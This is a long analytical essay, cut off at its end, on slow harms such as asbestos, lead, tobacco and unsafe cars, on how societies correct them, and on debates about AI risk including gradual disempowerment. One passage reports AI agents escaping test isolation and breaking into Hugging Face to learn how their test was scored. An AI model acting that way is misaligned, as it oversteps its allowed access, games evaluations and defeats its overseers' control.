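The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg quote an estimate that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 (65%) of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. It would also have saved 41 billion of the 67 billion guilders in expected building and compensation costs. The estimate comes from a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which had reason to prefer a high figure. It is right only if the expected total is right, most of the victims fell ill from dust they breathed after 1965, and a ban was workable that early.

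The total of 52,600 deaths is plausible if it includes lung cancer, but it would be more than twice too high as a count of mesotheliomas alone. *Update of predictions of mortality from pleural mesothelioma in the Netherlands* (Segura, Burdorf and Looman, 2003) counted 5,526 deaths from pleural mesothelioma in 1969–98. In *Vragen van het lid Van Kent (SP)* (Tweede Kamer, 2025), a record of questions in the Dutch parliament, a member put the number of mesothelioma victims so far at nearly 20,000, with about 550 more each year, which implies some 22,000 by 2030. Asbestos also causes one to two lung cancers for every mesothelioma in the Netherlands, according to the Dutch health council's advisory letter *Longkankersterfte door inhalatoire blootstelling aan asbest* (Gezondheidsraad, 2023). Together these figures give 44,000 to 66,000 deaths by 2030.

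A crude check also supports the 65% share. If every mesothelioma death came exactly 40 years after the exposure that caused it, a ban in 1965 would have prevented every death from 2005 on. About 8,000 of the 22,000 deaths came before 2005, so the ban would have prevented the other 14,000, or 64%.

Because latency varies, 64% is probably too high for mesothelioma. The Dutch men at greatest risk were born between 1938 and 1952, and many of them were already at work in 1965. Mesothelioma risk grows with the cube of time since exposure, so these men's risk came mostly from their earliest years of exposure, which a ban in 1965 could not have prevented. For lung cancer, 64% is probably too low. Lung cancer usually appears 20 to 25 years after first exposure, so an early ban would have started to prevent it in the late 1980s.

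The date of the ban is harder to defend. In 1965 experts had only just agreed about mesothelioma, and no country banned asbestos outright until the 1980s. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, still called asbestos "often irreplaceable" in 1967. This was too pessimistic, because some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s, but Gee and Greenberg themselves date substitutes for most uses to the 1970s. A ban would also have left asbestos in existing Dutch buildings, where repair and demolition workers would still have been exposed to it.

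A Dutch ban in 1975 is more plausible, because by then Swedish unions and building employers had agreed to stop using asbestos in new construction. Under the same 40-year rule, it would have prevented the deaths from 2015 on. That is nearly 20,000 deaths by 2030, a little over a third of the total, and more after that. The official ban date of 1993 matters less than it seems, because Dutch asbestos use was already very small after 1984.

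### The forecast of 250,000 deaths

In 1999 Peto and colleagues forecast about a quarter of a million mesothelioma deaths among men in Western Europe between 1995 and 2029, with a peak of about 9,000 a year around 2018. Their model multiplied a death rate for each age by a risk for each generation. They fitted it to deaths from cancer of the lung lining in 1970–89, then tested it on the years after 1990. It predicted 9,686 deaths among men aged 45 to 84 in seven countries, and there were 9,672.

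The model projected 190,200 deaths in six Western European countries by 2029. British records suggested 1.6 mesotheliomas for each recorded cancer of the lung lining, and adjusting for this raises the total to about 219,000. The six countries had 86% of Western Europe's deaths from these cancers, so the estimate for the whole region is about 255,000.

The next table compares this forecast with deaths to date plus estimates for the remaining years. The British row combines the 53,414 male deaths from 1995 to 2024 reported in *Mesothelioma mortality statistics by geographical area for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) with an assumed 1,650 a year until 2029. The Italian row combines the counts and projections of Sartore and colleagues. The Dutch row is based mostly on the projection by Segura and colleagues, whose predicted peak of about 500 deaths a year has proved roughly correct.

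| Mesothelioma deaths among men, 1995–2029 | 1999 forecast | Deaths so far plus later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 77,000 | about 62,000 |
| Italy | 28,300 | about 28,200 |
| Netherlands | 25,300 | about 14,000 |

The forecast was almost exactly right for Italy, about a quarter too high for Britain and about 80% too high for the Netherlands. But the Italian figure covers only mesothelioma of the lung lining. *The Epidemiological Surveillance of Mesothelioma Mortality in Italy* counts 11,161 deaths among men from mesothelioma at any site in 2010–19, about a fifth more than from the lung lining alone, so the forecast for Italy may have been too low. Across the three countries, deaths were about a fifth below the forecast. If the rest of Western Europe is similar, some 200,000 men will have died of mesothelioma by 2029.

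Most of the researchers behind the forecast recognised early that it was too high. *The Mesothelioma epidemic in Western Europe* (Pelucchi, Malvezzi and colleagues, 2004) found that deaths in 1995–99 were already 2% below prediction in Germany, 6% in Italy and 11% in France, with the largest gaps among younger men. The forecasters had assumed that men born around 1950 would be at as much risk as those born around 1945, when few in either group had yet reached the ages at which mesothelioma kills. In Britain, men born in 1935–39 were the worst affected. Tighter control of dust in the 1970s may have protected later generations more than expected, but the type of asbestos and the length of exposure also matter, and nobody has separated the effects of the three.

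The forecast also left out women and lung cancer. In Britain alone, 10,245 women died of mesothelioma between 1995 and 2024. With women and lung cancer included, the asbestos death toll in Western Europe will almost certainly have passed 250,000 by 2029.

### How long after a ban deaths fall

*Assessment of Global Trends in the Diagnosis of Mesothelioma* found that new mesothelioma cases start to fall about two decades after a complete ban. *Global burden of lung cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure* puts the delay at about 25 years for lung cancer caused by asbestos at work. Both figures are averages, and the delays vary widely.

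| Country | Ban | Peak of mesothelioma | Years from ban to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1982 | about 1990 (new cases among men) | 8 |
| Britain | 1999 | 2011–20 | 12–21 |
| Netherlands | 1993 | about 2017 | 24 |
| Italy | 1992 | 2020–24 (forecast) | 28–32 |

A ban often comes after asbestos use has already dropped, so its date is a poor starting point for counting deaths. The United States cut its use from about 800,000 tons in 1973 to 4,600 in 2003 without a lasting ban. *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023* recounts that a ban adopted in 1989 was overturned in 1991.

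*Incidence, mortality and survival in malignant pleural mesothelioma before and after asbestos* dates Sweden's mesothelioma peak to around 1990, which is too early for the country's asbestos ban to explain. Swedish asbestos imports fell sharply only from 1976, and because the disease takes 30 years or more to develop, the main benefit of the restrictions should have come after 2005.

A better test is to compare people who started work before and after the restrictions. Järvholm and Burdorf did this in 2015 and found a lower risk of pleural mesothelioma among Swedish men who had started work after the ban. *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986* reports their view that the decline was mainly among younger generations of workers. This is the strongest evidence that the ban worked, and it took three decades to collect. Older Swedes remained at risk. *Occupation and mesothelioma in Sweden*,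 which covers the 27 years after the ban, reports about 120 new cases a year.

### Asbestos in the world today

The usual estimate of asbestos deaths worldwide, 255,000 a year from *Global Asbestos Disaster* (2018), is probably too high. For the Netherlands, the study attributes 3,862 lung cancer deaths in one year to asbestos, or 6.7 for each mesothelioma. The Dutch Health Council (Gezondheidsraad) calls this a gross overestimate and puts the number for that year at between 548 and 1,096. *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* also gives a much lower ratio, estimating about one lung cancer death for each mesothelioma death, and around 5,000 deaths a year from all asbestos diseases.

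The Global Burden of Disease project estimates that mesothelioma kills about 29,000 people a year worldwide. If asbestos causes one or two lung cancer deaths for each mesothelioma death, the two cancers together would kill 58,000 to 87,000 people a year. An older World Health Organization estimate, which includes asbestosis, is 107,000. The ratio of lung cancer to mesothelioma varies with the type of asbestos, and poorer countries miss many cases, so the true toll could be well above these figures.

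In most of Western Europe the correction counts as a success, because new exposure is now a small fraction of what it was and people who started work later are safer. But it was slow, especially between 1960 and 1990, when use was still heavy even though the evidence of harm was already established. Elsewhere the correction has largely failed. The world still used about 1.3 million tons of asbestos in 2022, down from a peak of 4.7 million in 1980. *Asbestos Consumption and Malignant Mesothelioma Mortality Trends in the Major User Countries* found that China used 161% more asbestos between 1993 and 2012 than in the previous twenty years, and India used 127% more.

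Many of the countries that use the most asbestos do not record the deaths it causes. Kameda, Takahashi and colleagues (2014), in *Asbestos*, divided 53 countries in and around Europe by whether they had banned asbestos. The 19 without a ban accounted for 97% of the region's use in 2001–12 but only 123 of its 71,686 recorded mesothelioma deaths in 1994–2010. Russia and Kazakhstan, which both mine asbestos, reported none to the World Health Organization. If asbestos diseases take as long to develop there as elsewhere, the asbestos that people handle today will still be causing deaths in the 2060s.

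## What correction restored, and the case for trial and error

When people say a slow harm has been corrected, they may mean that new damage has nearly stopped, that the victims have recovered, that they have received compensation, or that the society can still correct its next mistake. A society's correction capacity is its means of noticing a harm, agreeing on it and forcing a change, through science, the press, courts, elections and protest.

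In rich countries, correction greatly reduced new damage from lead, cigarettes, unsafe cars and asbestos, and none of the four destroyed those countries' ability to correct mistakes. Few victims recovered, and compensation was uneven.

| Harm | New damage | Recovery | Payment | Correction capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Leaded petrol has gone; old paint, soil and pipes remain | IQ losses mostly last for life | Almost none to those exposed | Judges upheld petrol limits without proof of actual harm |
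| Cigarettes | The share of American adults who smoke has more than halved | Large for people who quit early | Mostly to governments | Scientists and courts outlasted the industry's campaign |
| Unsafe cars | Equipment prevented 56% of expected deaths in 2012 | Many of the injured, none of the dead | Insurance, and some lawsuits over design | Regulators later found and reduced the danger of air bags to children |
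| Asbestos | Little new exposure in Western Europe | Almost none | Many claimants, often late and in part | Unions and researchers could still press for bans |

Smokers who quit early fared much better than children who had already been exposed to lead. Drugs can remove some lead from a child's blood, but this does not seem to undo the harm. Rogan and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Chelation Therapy with Succimer on Neuropsychological Development in Children Exposed to Lead*, tested one such drug against a placebo in 780 toddlers. It lowered their blood lead but did not raise their scores on tests of thinking and behaviour.

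Some corrections also improved society's ability to correct other harms. The fight over car safety left the United States with a permanent safety agency and a record of every fatal crash, and the tobacco lawsuits forced cigarette makers to publish millions of pages of internal documents.

### Who received the money

In November 1998 the largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating sick smokers. At 480,000 smoking deaths a year, about 12 million Americans die of smoking in that time, so the settlement comes to roughly $17,000 per death. It set nothing aside for smokers or their families. The companies promptly raised the price of a pack by about 45 cents, so smokers paid much of the money, though the higher price also led some to quit.

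Individual smokers had to sue. In 2015 three companies agreed to pay $100 million to settle more than 400 federal cases from Florida, an average of about $250,000 per case before legal fees. Canadian smokers won more, but slowly. In March 2025 an Ontario court approved a plan under which three companies will pay C$32.5 billion, most of it to provincial governments and over C$6 billion to smokers and their heirs. Part of the plan settles lawsuits that began in Quebec in 1998, including one named for Jean-Yves Blais, who died in 2012.

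People with asbestos diseases have received more, but lawyers took a large share. The RAND Corporation's *Asbestos Litigation* (Carroll et al., 2005) found that about 730,000 Americans had filed claims by 2002, and that companies and insurers had spent $70 billion on them. Claimants kept about 42% of that, an average of about $40,000 each. Many of them had fairly mild conditions, so the average is a poor guide to what a dying person received.

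By then dozens of asbestos companies had gone bankrupt. The trust that took over the debts of Johns-Manville, once the largest American producer, has paid 10% or less of the listed value of each claim since the mid-1990s. Britain set up a scheme in 2014 for people with mesothelioma who cannot trace a responsible employer or insurer. It covers only those diagnosed since July 2012, which excludes most people who had died of the disease by 2014.

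People harmed by lead and unsafe cars received less compensation for the delay itself. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to ten Californian cities and counties over lead paint, but the money was for making homes safe, not for compensating the people who had grown up in them. American courts long doubted that carmakers had any duty to make a car safe to crash in. In 1968 an appeals court recognised such a duty in the case of a driver whose steering column had struck him in the head.

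Compensation works poorly for slow harms in general. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a review of books on risk, cites research showing that American injury law had neither deterred companies from causing latent injuries nor paid victims in proportion to their harm. This is because by the time a worker falls ill, forty years may have passed, the employer may be gone, and the managers responsible have retired.

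### The argument for small steps

One can still make a serious case that this record is reassuring. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 54 years in 1920 to 79 in 2014, while Americans breathed lead, smoked heavily, worked with asbestos and drove dangerous cars. The harms slowed the rise but did not stop it. A society that makes large mistakes and still grows healthier must be doing something right, and several thinkers have tried to explain what.

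The philosopher Karl Popper gave one explanation in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian reformers, who try to rebuild all of society to fit an ideal plan, with piecemeal reformers, who look for the worst present evils and change one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts. If a single reform goes wrong, Popper argued, the damage is limited and fairly easy to repair. When a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result.

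Popper also thought that utopian plans tend to destroy the means of correcting them. Rebuilding a society takes a long time and hurts many people, so the planners need strong central power and have to ignore complaints. Eventually they can't learn whether their measures work, because people are afraid to tell them. Popper valued democracy largely because it lets citizens remove a bad government without bloodshed.

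In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. In theory, she should rank all the values at stake, list every possible policy, and work out which serves those values best. He argues that this is possible only for very simple problems. In practice, he writes, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, see what happens and adjust.

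Lindblom argued that officials using this method already know roughly what a small step will do, because they have taken similar steps before. Each step tests the prediction behind it, and a mistake can be corrected fairly quickly. He also relied on what he called watchdogs, the other agencies and pressure groups that will usually defend an interest one agency neglects.

Slow harms expose a weakness in trial and error, because people who do not know that they are victims cannot organise. In the 1950s no pressure group spoke for the men who would die of mesothelioma in the 1990s. Yehezkel Dror raised a broader objection in *Muddling Through—"Science" or Inertia?* (1964). He argued that small steps work only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the available remedies stay much the same over time, because otherwise past steps are a poor guide to the next one.

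### Wildavsky on safety through error

Aaron Wildavsky, also a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to technological danger. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* soon after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that people learn from errors, so preventing every error also prevents the learning that makes later versions safer. Most machines are unreliable at first and improve because people use them.

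Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing a danger before it appears, from resilience, the ability to overcome difficulties after they occur. He thought a society needs both but easily spends too much on anticipation. Far more harms are possible than ever happen, and guarding against all of them uses up money and skill that people will need when something unexpected goes wrong. It also favours large organisations, which can afford the precautions but tend to respond to a surprise in the same way, and so may all be wrong together.

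In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm but holds that resilience is usually better. According to Short, Wildavsky makes an exception only when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. If either condition is missing, prevention may do more harm than good.

The book also describes what Wildavsky calls the rule of sacrifice: a system stays safe as a whole because its parts take risks and some of them fail. In a competitive market, for example, a firm with a bad product goes out of business and the others learn from it. Wildavsky states that this works only if the failure of one part does not bring down the parts that could replace it. Short points out that large, closely connected systems often violate this condition.

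Short agrees with Wildavsky that many benefits can be found only by taking risks. But he objects that Wildavsky adds up gains and losses across society and pays little attention to who bears them. This objection is damaging in the case of slow harms. Nobody asked the children who lost IQ points to lead whether they accepted the risk, and the smoother engines of the 1960s gave them little that the next generation of cars did not also provide.

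Short also disputes Wildavsky's evidence. Wildavsky argued that because "society gets safer despite the continuous introduction of new hazards", the safety that new things bring must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones scientists have only just discovered, and that better health owes a good deal to public monitoring, which governments set up in anticipation of trouble. The rise in life expectancy therefore supports Wildavsky less than it seems to, since it came partly from clean water and vaccination, which are largely preventive.

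The slow harms also do not fit Wildavsky's description of a good trial. He recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses", but leaded petrol went into nearly every car in the country. Its sellers paid for most of the safety research, and hardly anyone recorded the effects. A smaller trial, with independent blood tests from the start, would have been closer to what he recommended and would probably have ended sooner.

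### Deaths from acting too soon

Anyone arguing for earlier action has to account for the harm that caution causes. The best-studied example is the approval of new medicines. In 1962, after thalidomide had harmed some 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked before selling them. American patients then often waited years for drugs that Europeans could already buy.

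Researchers usually estimate the toll of such waiting by taking drugs that other countries approved first, estimating how many Americans each would have saved in a year, and multiplying by the years of delay. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, Gieringer (1985) estimated that delay resulted in 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost per decade. He estimated that the stricter American rules prevented 5,000 to 10,000 more casualties per decade than other countries' looser rules would have.

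Such estimates, like those for slow harms, depend on the chosen start date. The pharmacologist William Wardell claimed that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol was a beta-blocker, and a large trial in 1975 suggested that it helped people survive after a heart attack. The United States approved the first beta-blocker for that purpose in November 1981. If the delay is counted from 1975, it lasted six years and, by Wardell's figure, led to up to 60,000 deaths. But much stronger evidence came only in the spring of 1981, from a Norwegian trial of another beta-blocker, and approval followed within months.

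Practolol also turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American caution therefore spared people these injuries, though it exposed them to another harm. Doctors also would not have prescribed the drug to everyone at once, since many eligible patients were still not getting beta-blockers in the 1990s.

A later change in the rules allows a better test. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which sped up its decisions. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. It put the harm from all drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 life-years at most. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter,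 Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later than other drugs did. Faster review therefore did some harm, but on these estimates it saved more life-years than it lost.

Excess caution looks much like a slow harm. Nobody can identify the patients who would have lived, and officials get far more blame for a bad drug than for a good one that arrives late. Here too the correction was late. Economists were documenting the problem by the early 1970s, about twenty years before the 1992 law. Pressure from people with AIDS, who protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, helped bring about the change.

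The numbers are larger for nuclear power, which Wildavsky was defending from what he saw as an unfair standard. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that reactors prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have produced the reactors' electricity, and multiplied that amount of electricity by the number of deaths each fuel causes per unit.

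The widely used European figures behind such calculations are about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and less than 0.1 for nuclear power. A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity that 100,000 American homes use in a year. The coal figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 98, but even 6 is far higher than the figure for nuclear power.

Sovacool and colleagues replied in 2013 that the comparison should be with renewable energy and energy saving, which would make the benefit of nuclear power much smaller. Their point is fair for the future but weaker for the 1970s and 1980s, when wind and solar power were too expensive to replace many reactors and coal was the usual alternative.

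Existing reactors prevented the 1.84 million deaths, but the toll of caution comes from reactors that countries closed or never built. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, estimated that up to 9.5 million deaths would have been avoided if nuclear power had kept spreading as fast as it did before the 1970s. This counterfactual is extreme. It assumes that costs would have kept falling and demand would have kept up, and it counts the whole slowdown toward the toll of caution, whatever caused it.

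Germany's decision to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident gives a smaller and firmer figure. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) used hourly records to predict which power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants replaced much of the lost nuclear power, and that the added pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The estimate assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power either way, which is uncertain because the movement that wanted the reactors closed also campaigned for renewables.

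These tolls are large enough to matter. Even Gieringer's highest figure, 120,000 lives in a decade, is only half the number of deaths that a single year's delay in American tobacco control seems to have caused, but it is several times the probable toll of late car safety standards in the 1960s. Nuclear power may be the one case where the toll of excess caution rivals that of the worst slow harms, although nobody has separated the effect of caution from that of high building costs.

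### How often are warnings false?

The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, in 2001, dealt with harms that governments had tackled too late. Critics could fairly ask about warnings that proved wrong, and the second volume, in 2013, included a chapter on them. The agency looked at 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. It counted a case as a false positive only if a government had regulated as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary.

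Only four of the 88 cases passed: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Most of the other 84 were real risks, cases scientists have not yet settled, alarms that led to no regulation, or choices in which reducing one risk increased another.

The swine flu case shows the harm a false positive can do. The United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one additional case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse, per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 cases in all. The false alarm over saccharin did less damage. After the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer, American packets carried a warning from 1977 until 2000, by which time it was clear that the mechanism did not apply to humans.

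The 88 cases are ones that critics had complained about, not a sample of all regulations, so four out of 88, or about 5%, is not the share of precautionary rules that are mistaken. The most likely harm from caution is that nobody develops a useful product because the rules make it too expensive. The count misses this because such a product leaves no record for a critic to find. A useful drug that arrives six years late is also not a false alarm by this definition, since a rule requiring tests may be reasonable in general.

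*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, an earlier article on the same four cases, concludes that worries about false positives are no reasonable argument against future precaution. That conclusion is too strong. The review shows that many famous "false alarms" were not false, which weakens a common argument against acting early, but it cannot show that excess caution is rare or does little harm.

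### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had enormous effects. They argue that AI affects society when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that wide use takes decades because organisations change slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

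If that is right, people will have time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations test a system on less important tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, the organisation would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more observations then settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on future events, so more observation now will not remove the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor class a catastrophe caused by AI systems pursuing the wrong goals as speculative, like the asteroid strike, and they argue that governments should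 not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

They particularly oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that it would leave AI in the hands of a few companies and make everyone depend on the same few systems and defences. They prefer resilience: a strong free press, better technical knowledge in government, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems, and defences at the points where attacks do damage.

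The definition of speculative risk doesn't justify as much as they claim. Even if research could settle a question, the danger may still be likely, and the research may not finish in time. The asteroid was easy to wait for because astronomers knew when it would pass and could measure its path years earlier. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reject setting such risks aside. They also dispute that advanced AI will spread slowly, and they expect a sudden jump in its abilities.

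Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the drawbacks of precaution in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They accept that precaution is sometimes justified but ask for stronger reasons when a rule restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Their examples include American attempts to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. Courts and later governments undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

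In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American federal government is poor at all of this. By November 2026 they had not seen much improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. The strategy therefore depends on institutions that, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, are not yet doing the work.

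Events in the summer of 2026 gave their view some support. Hundreds of OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the test was scored. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that the public learned of such behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The reaction was fierce. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

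Unlike a break-in, a slow harm has no single date, victim or culprit. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself describes this difficulty by comparing self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people know what to blame and the company suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media has done, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to collect evidence early. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have been clearer that resilience is also meant for such diffuse risks.

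Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also limits the whole framework, saying that it holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. Dror made a similar objection to Lindblom, that small steps work only while the next problem resembles the last.

### What trial and error needs

Trial and error is a sound way to deal with new dangers as long as errors are limited in size, warning signals arrive in time, and the ability to correct errors survives them.

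An error is bounded if it leaves enough people and resources unharmed to recover from it. To meet this condition, Popper proposed changing one institution at a time, and Wildavsky proposed keeping many independent alternatives. Wildavsky applied the condition even to nuclear power, which he was defending. He wrote in his 1979 letter that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. The four slow harms were very widespread, but each damaged only part of what a society needs. Even when lead exposure was at its worst, the country had plenty of people able to study lead and legislate against it.

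A signal arrives in time if people can see the damage and trace it to its cause before much more of it becomes unavoidable. Cars came closest to meeting this condition because crashes kill at once, though people still blamed drivers. Asbestos fell far short because its diseases appear long after exposure. Most of the avoidable toll in the earlier cases comes from late signals, and better monitoring could have reduced it without any ban.

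A society can still correct an error that leaves people able to discover it, argue about it openly and force those responsible to stop. Lead, cigarettes, cars and asbestos injured people but left elections, courts and newspapers largely intact, so societies could still act, even decades late. Other harms may weaken the institutions needed to correct them, and these cases cannot show what would happen then.

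This last condition matters most in Wildavsky's reasoning. He wrote that the more people trust future generations to choose wisely, or at least no worse than the present one, the more they can rely on resilience and the less they need to anticipate. The same reasoning favours preventing mistakes that might leave later generations less able to choose.

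## Why a loss of power could prevent its own correction

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies to AI even if no machine rebels and no one plans it. Companies, officials and ordinary people would hand over one task after another because AI did it better or more cheaply. Each handover might be sensible in itself, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that together they "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". Lead and cigarettes never subverted those mechanisms.

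### Why institutions serve people

In this account, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to please people because they depend on them. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and general consent. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

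In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of the economy has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and because she earns wages herself. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work, including whatever new work appears, people may have no other work to move to. Wages would then shrink as a share of the economy, and firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

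Competition would drive the change, because a firm that made a person check every decision would be slower than its rivals and lose business to them. Students would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, and the resulting shortage of skilled people would push employers to adopt AI even sooner.

States have extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, much like a rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries illustrate the worry better because many of their citizens live comfortably and still have little say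 in government. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

Soldiers and police come from the population, so even a dictator has to worry that they will refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Automated weapons would remove that worry, and automated surveillance could identify a protest's organisers before it began. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, the laws might become too complicated for a citizen to challenge without another AI system's help.

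The argument about culture is more speculative. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues think that harmful ideas could survive without human followers once AI systems write, recommend and learn from much of what circulates. Their example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a short prompt can now reproduce the character in models from other companies. Behaviour can therefore pass from one AI system to another, but in this case people spread it, and Sydney did little harm.

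### Why checks and balances may not help

The economy, culture and the state might fail to keep one another in check. If AI took most people's jobs, for example, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem. Citizens who used to support the state through their taxes would then depend on it for their living, so the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them.

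A loss of influence in one area could also cause losses in the others. AI companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and grow richer still. Tobacco companies once used their profits this way to influence governments and public attitudes.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people would be prosperous and safe, with efficient public services, but would have less and less influence over the direction of society. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be harder to correct in one respect, because the usual signs of a slow harm, such as deaths or falling incomes, would be missing.

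Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related "accumulative" danger, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and lost trust, gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require a collapse, so there might never be a day when everybody could see that something had gone wrong.

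### The damage falls on the means of correction

Each institution that helped correct earlier mistakes depends on people having some influence. The right-hand column of the table lists possibilities, mostly from Kulveit and colleagues, none of which has fully happened anywhere.

| Means of correction | An earlier use | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Needleman's team showed that low levels of lead harm children | People can check AI systems only with the help of other AI systems |
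| The press | A television presenter pressed the British government for a cot death campaign | AI systems write and select most of what people read |
| Courts | Judges upheld the first limits on lead in petrol | The law becomes too complex for people to use alone |
| Elections | Congress passed a car safety law | The state no longer depends on voters' work and taxes |
| Unions | Swedish unions and employers agreed to stop using asbestos in new construction | Employers can replace strikers with AI |
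| Protest | People with AIDS pressed for faster drug approval | The police can stop a protest before it starts |

Cigarette makers attacked some of these institutions too and probably delayed correction by years. But they were one industry among many, and they had to persuade scientists, journalists and politicians whom they could not replace.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as a loss of influence that they will never have a realistic way to restore. A society could lose influence and still be able to regain it, as rich countries eventually reversed most of their exposure to lead and asbestos. The case for relying on late correction fails only if the society also loses the means to regain its influence.

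### How a shrinking chance changes the outcome

A small model makes the difference exact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a society has a 3% chance each year of correcting some harm. The average wait is then 1/0.03, or about 33 years, close to the 35 years Britain took to ban asbestos after experts agreed that it causes mesothelioma. If the harm does one unit of damage a year, the average toll is about 33 units. That loss may be terrible, but it is finite, and the society is certain to correct the harm eventually.

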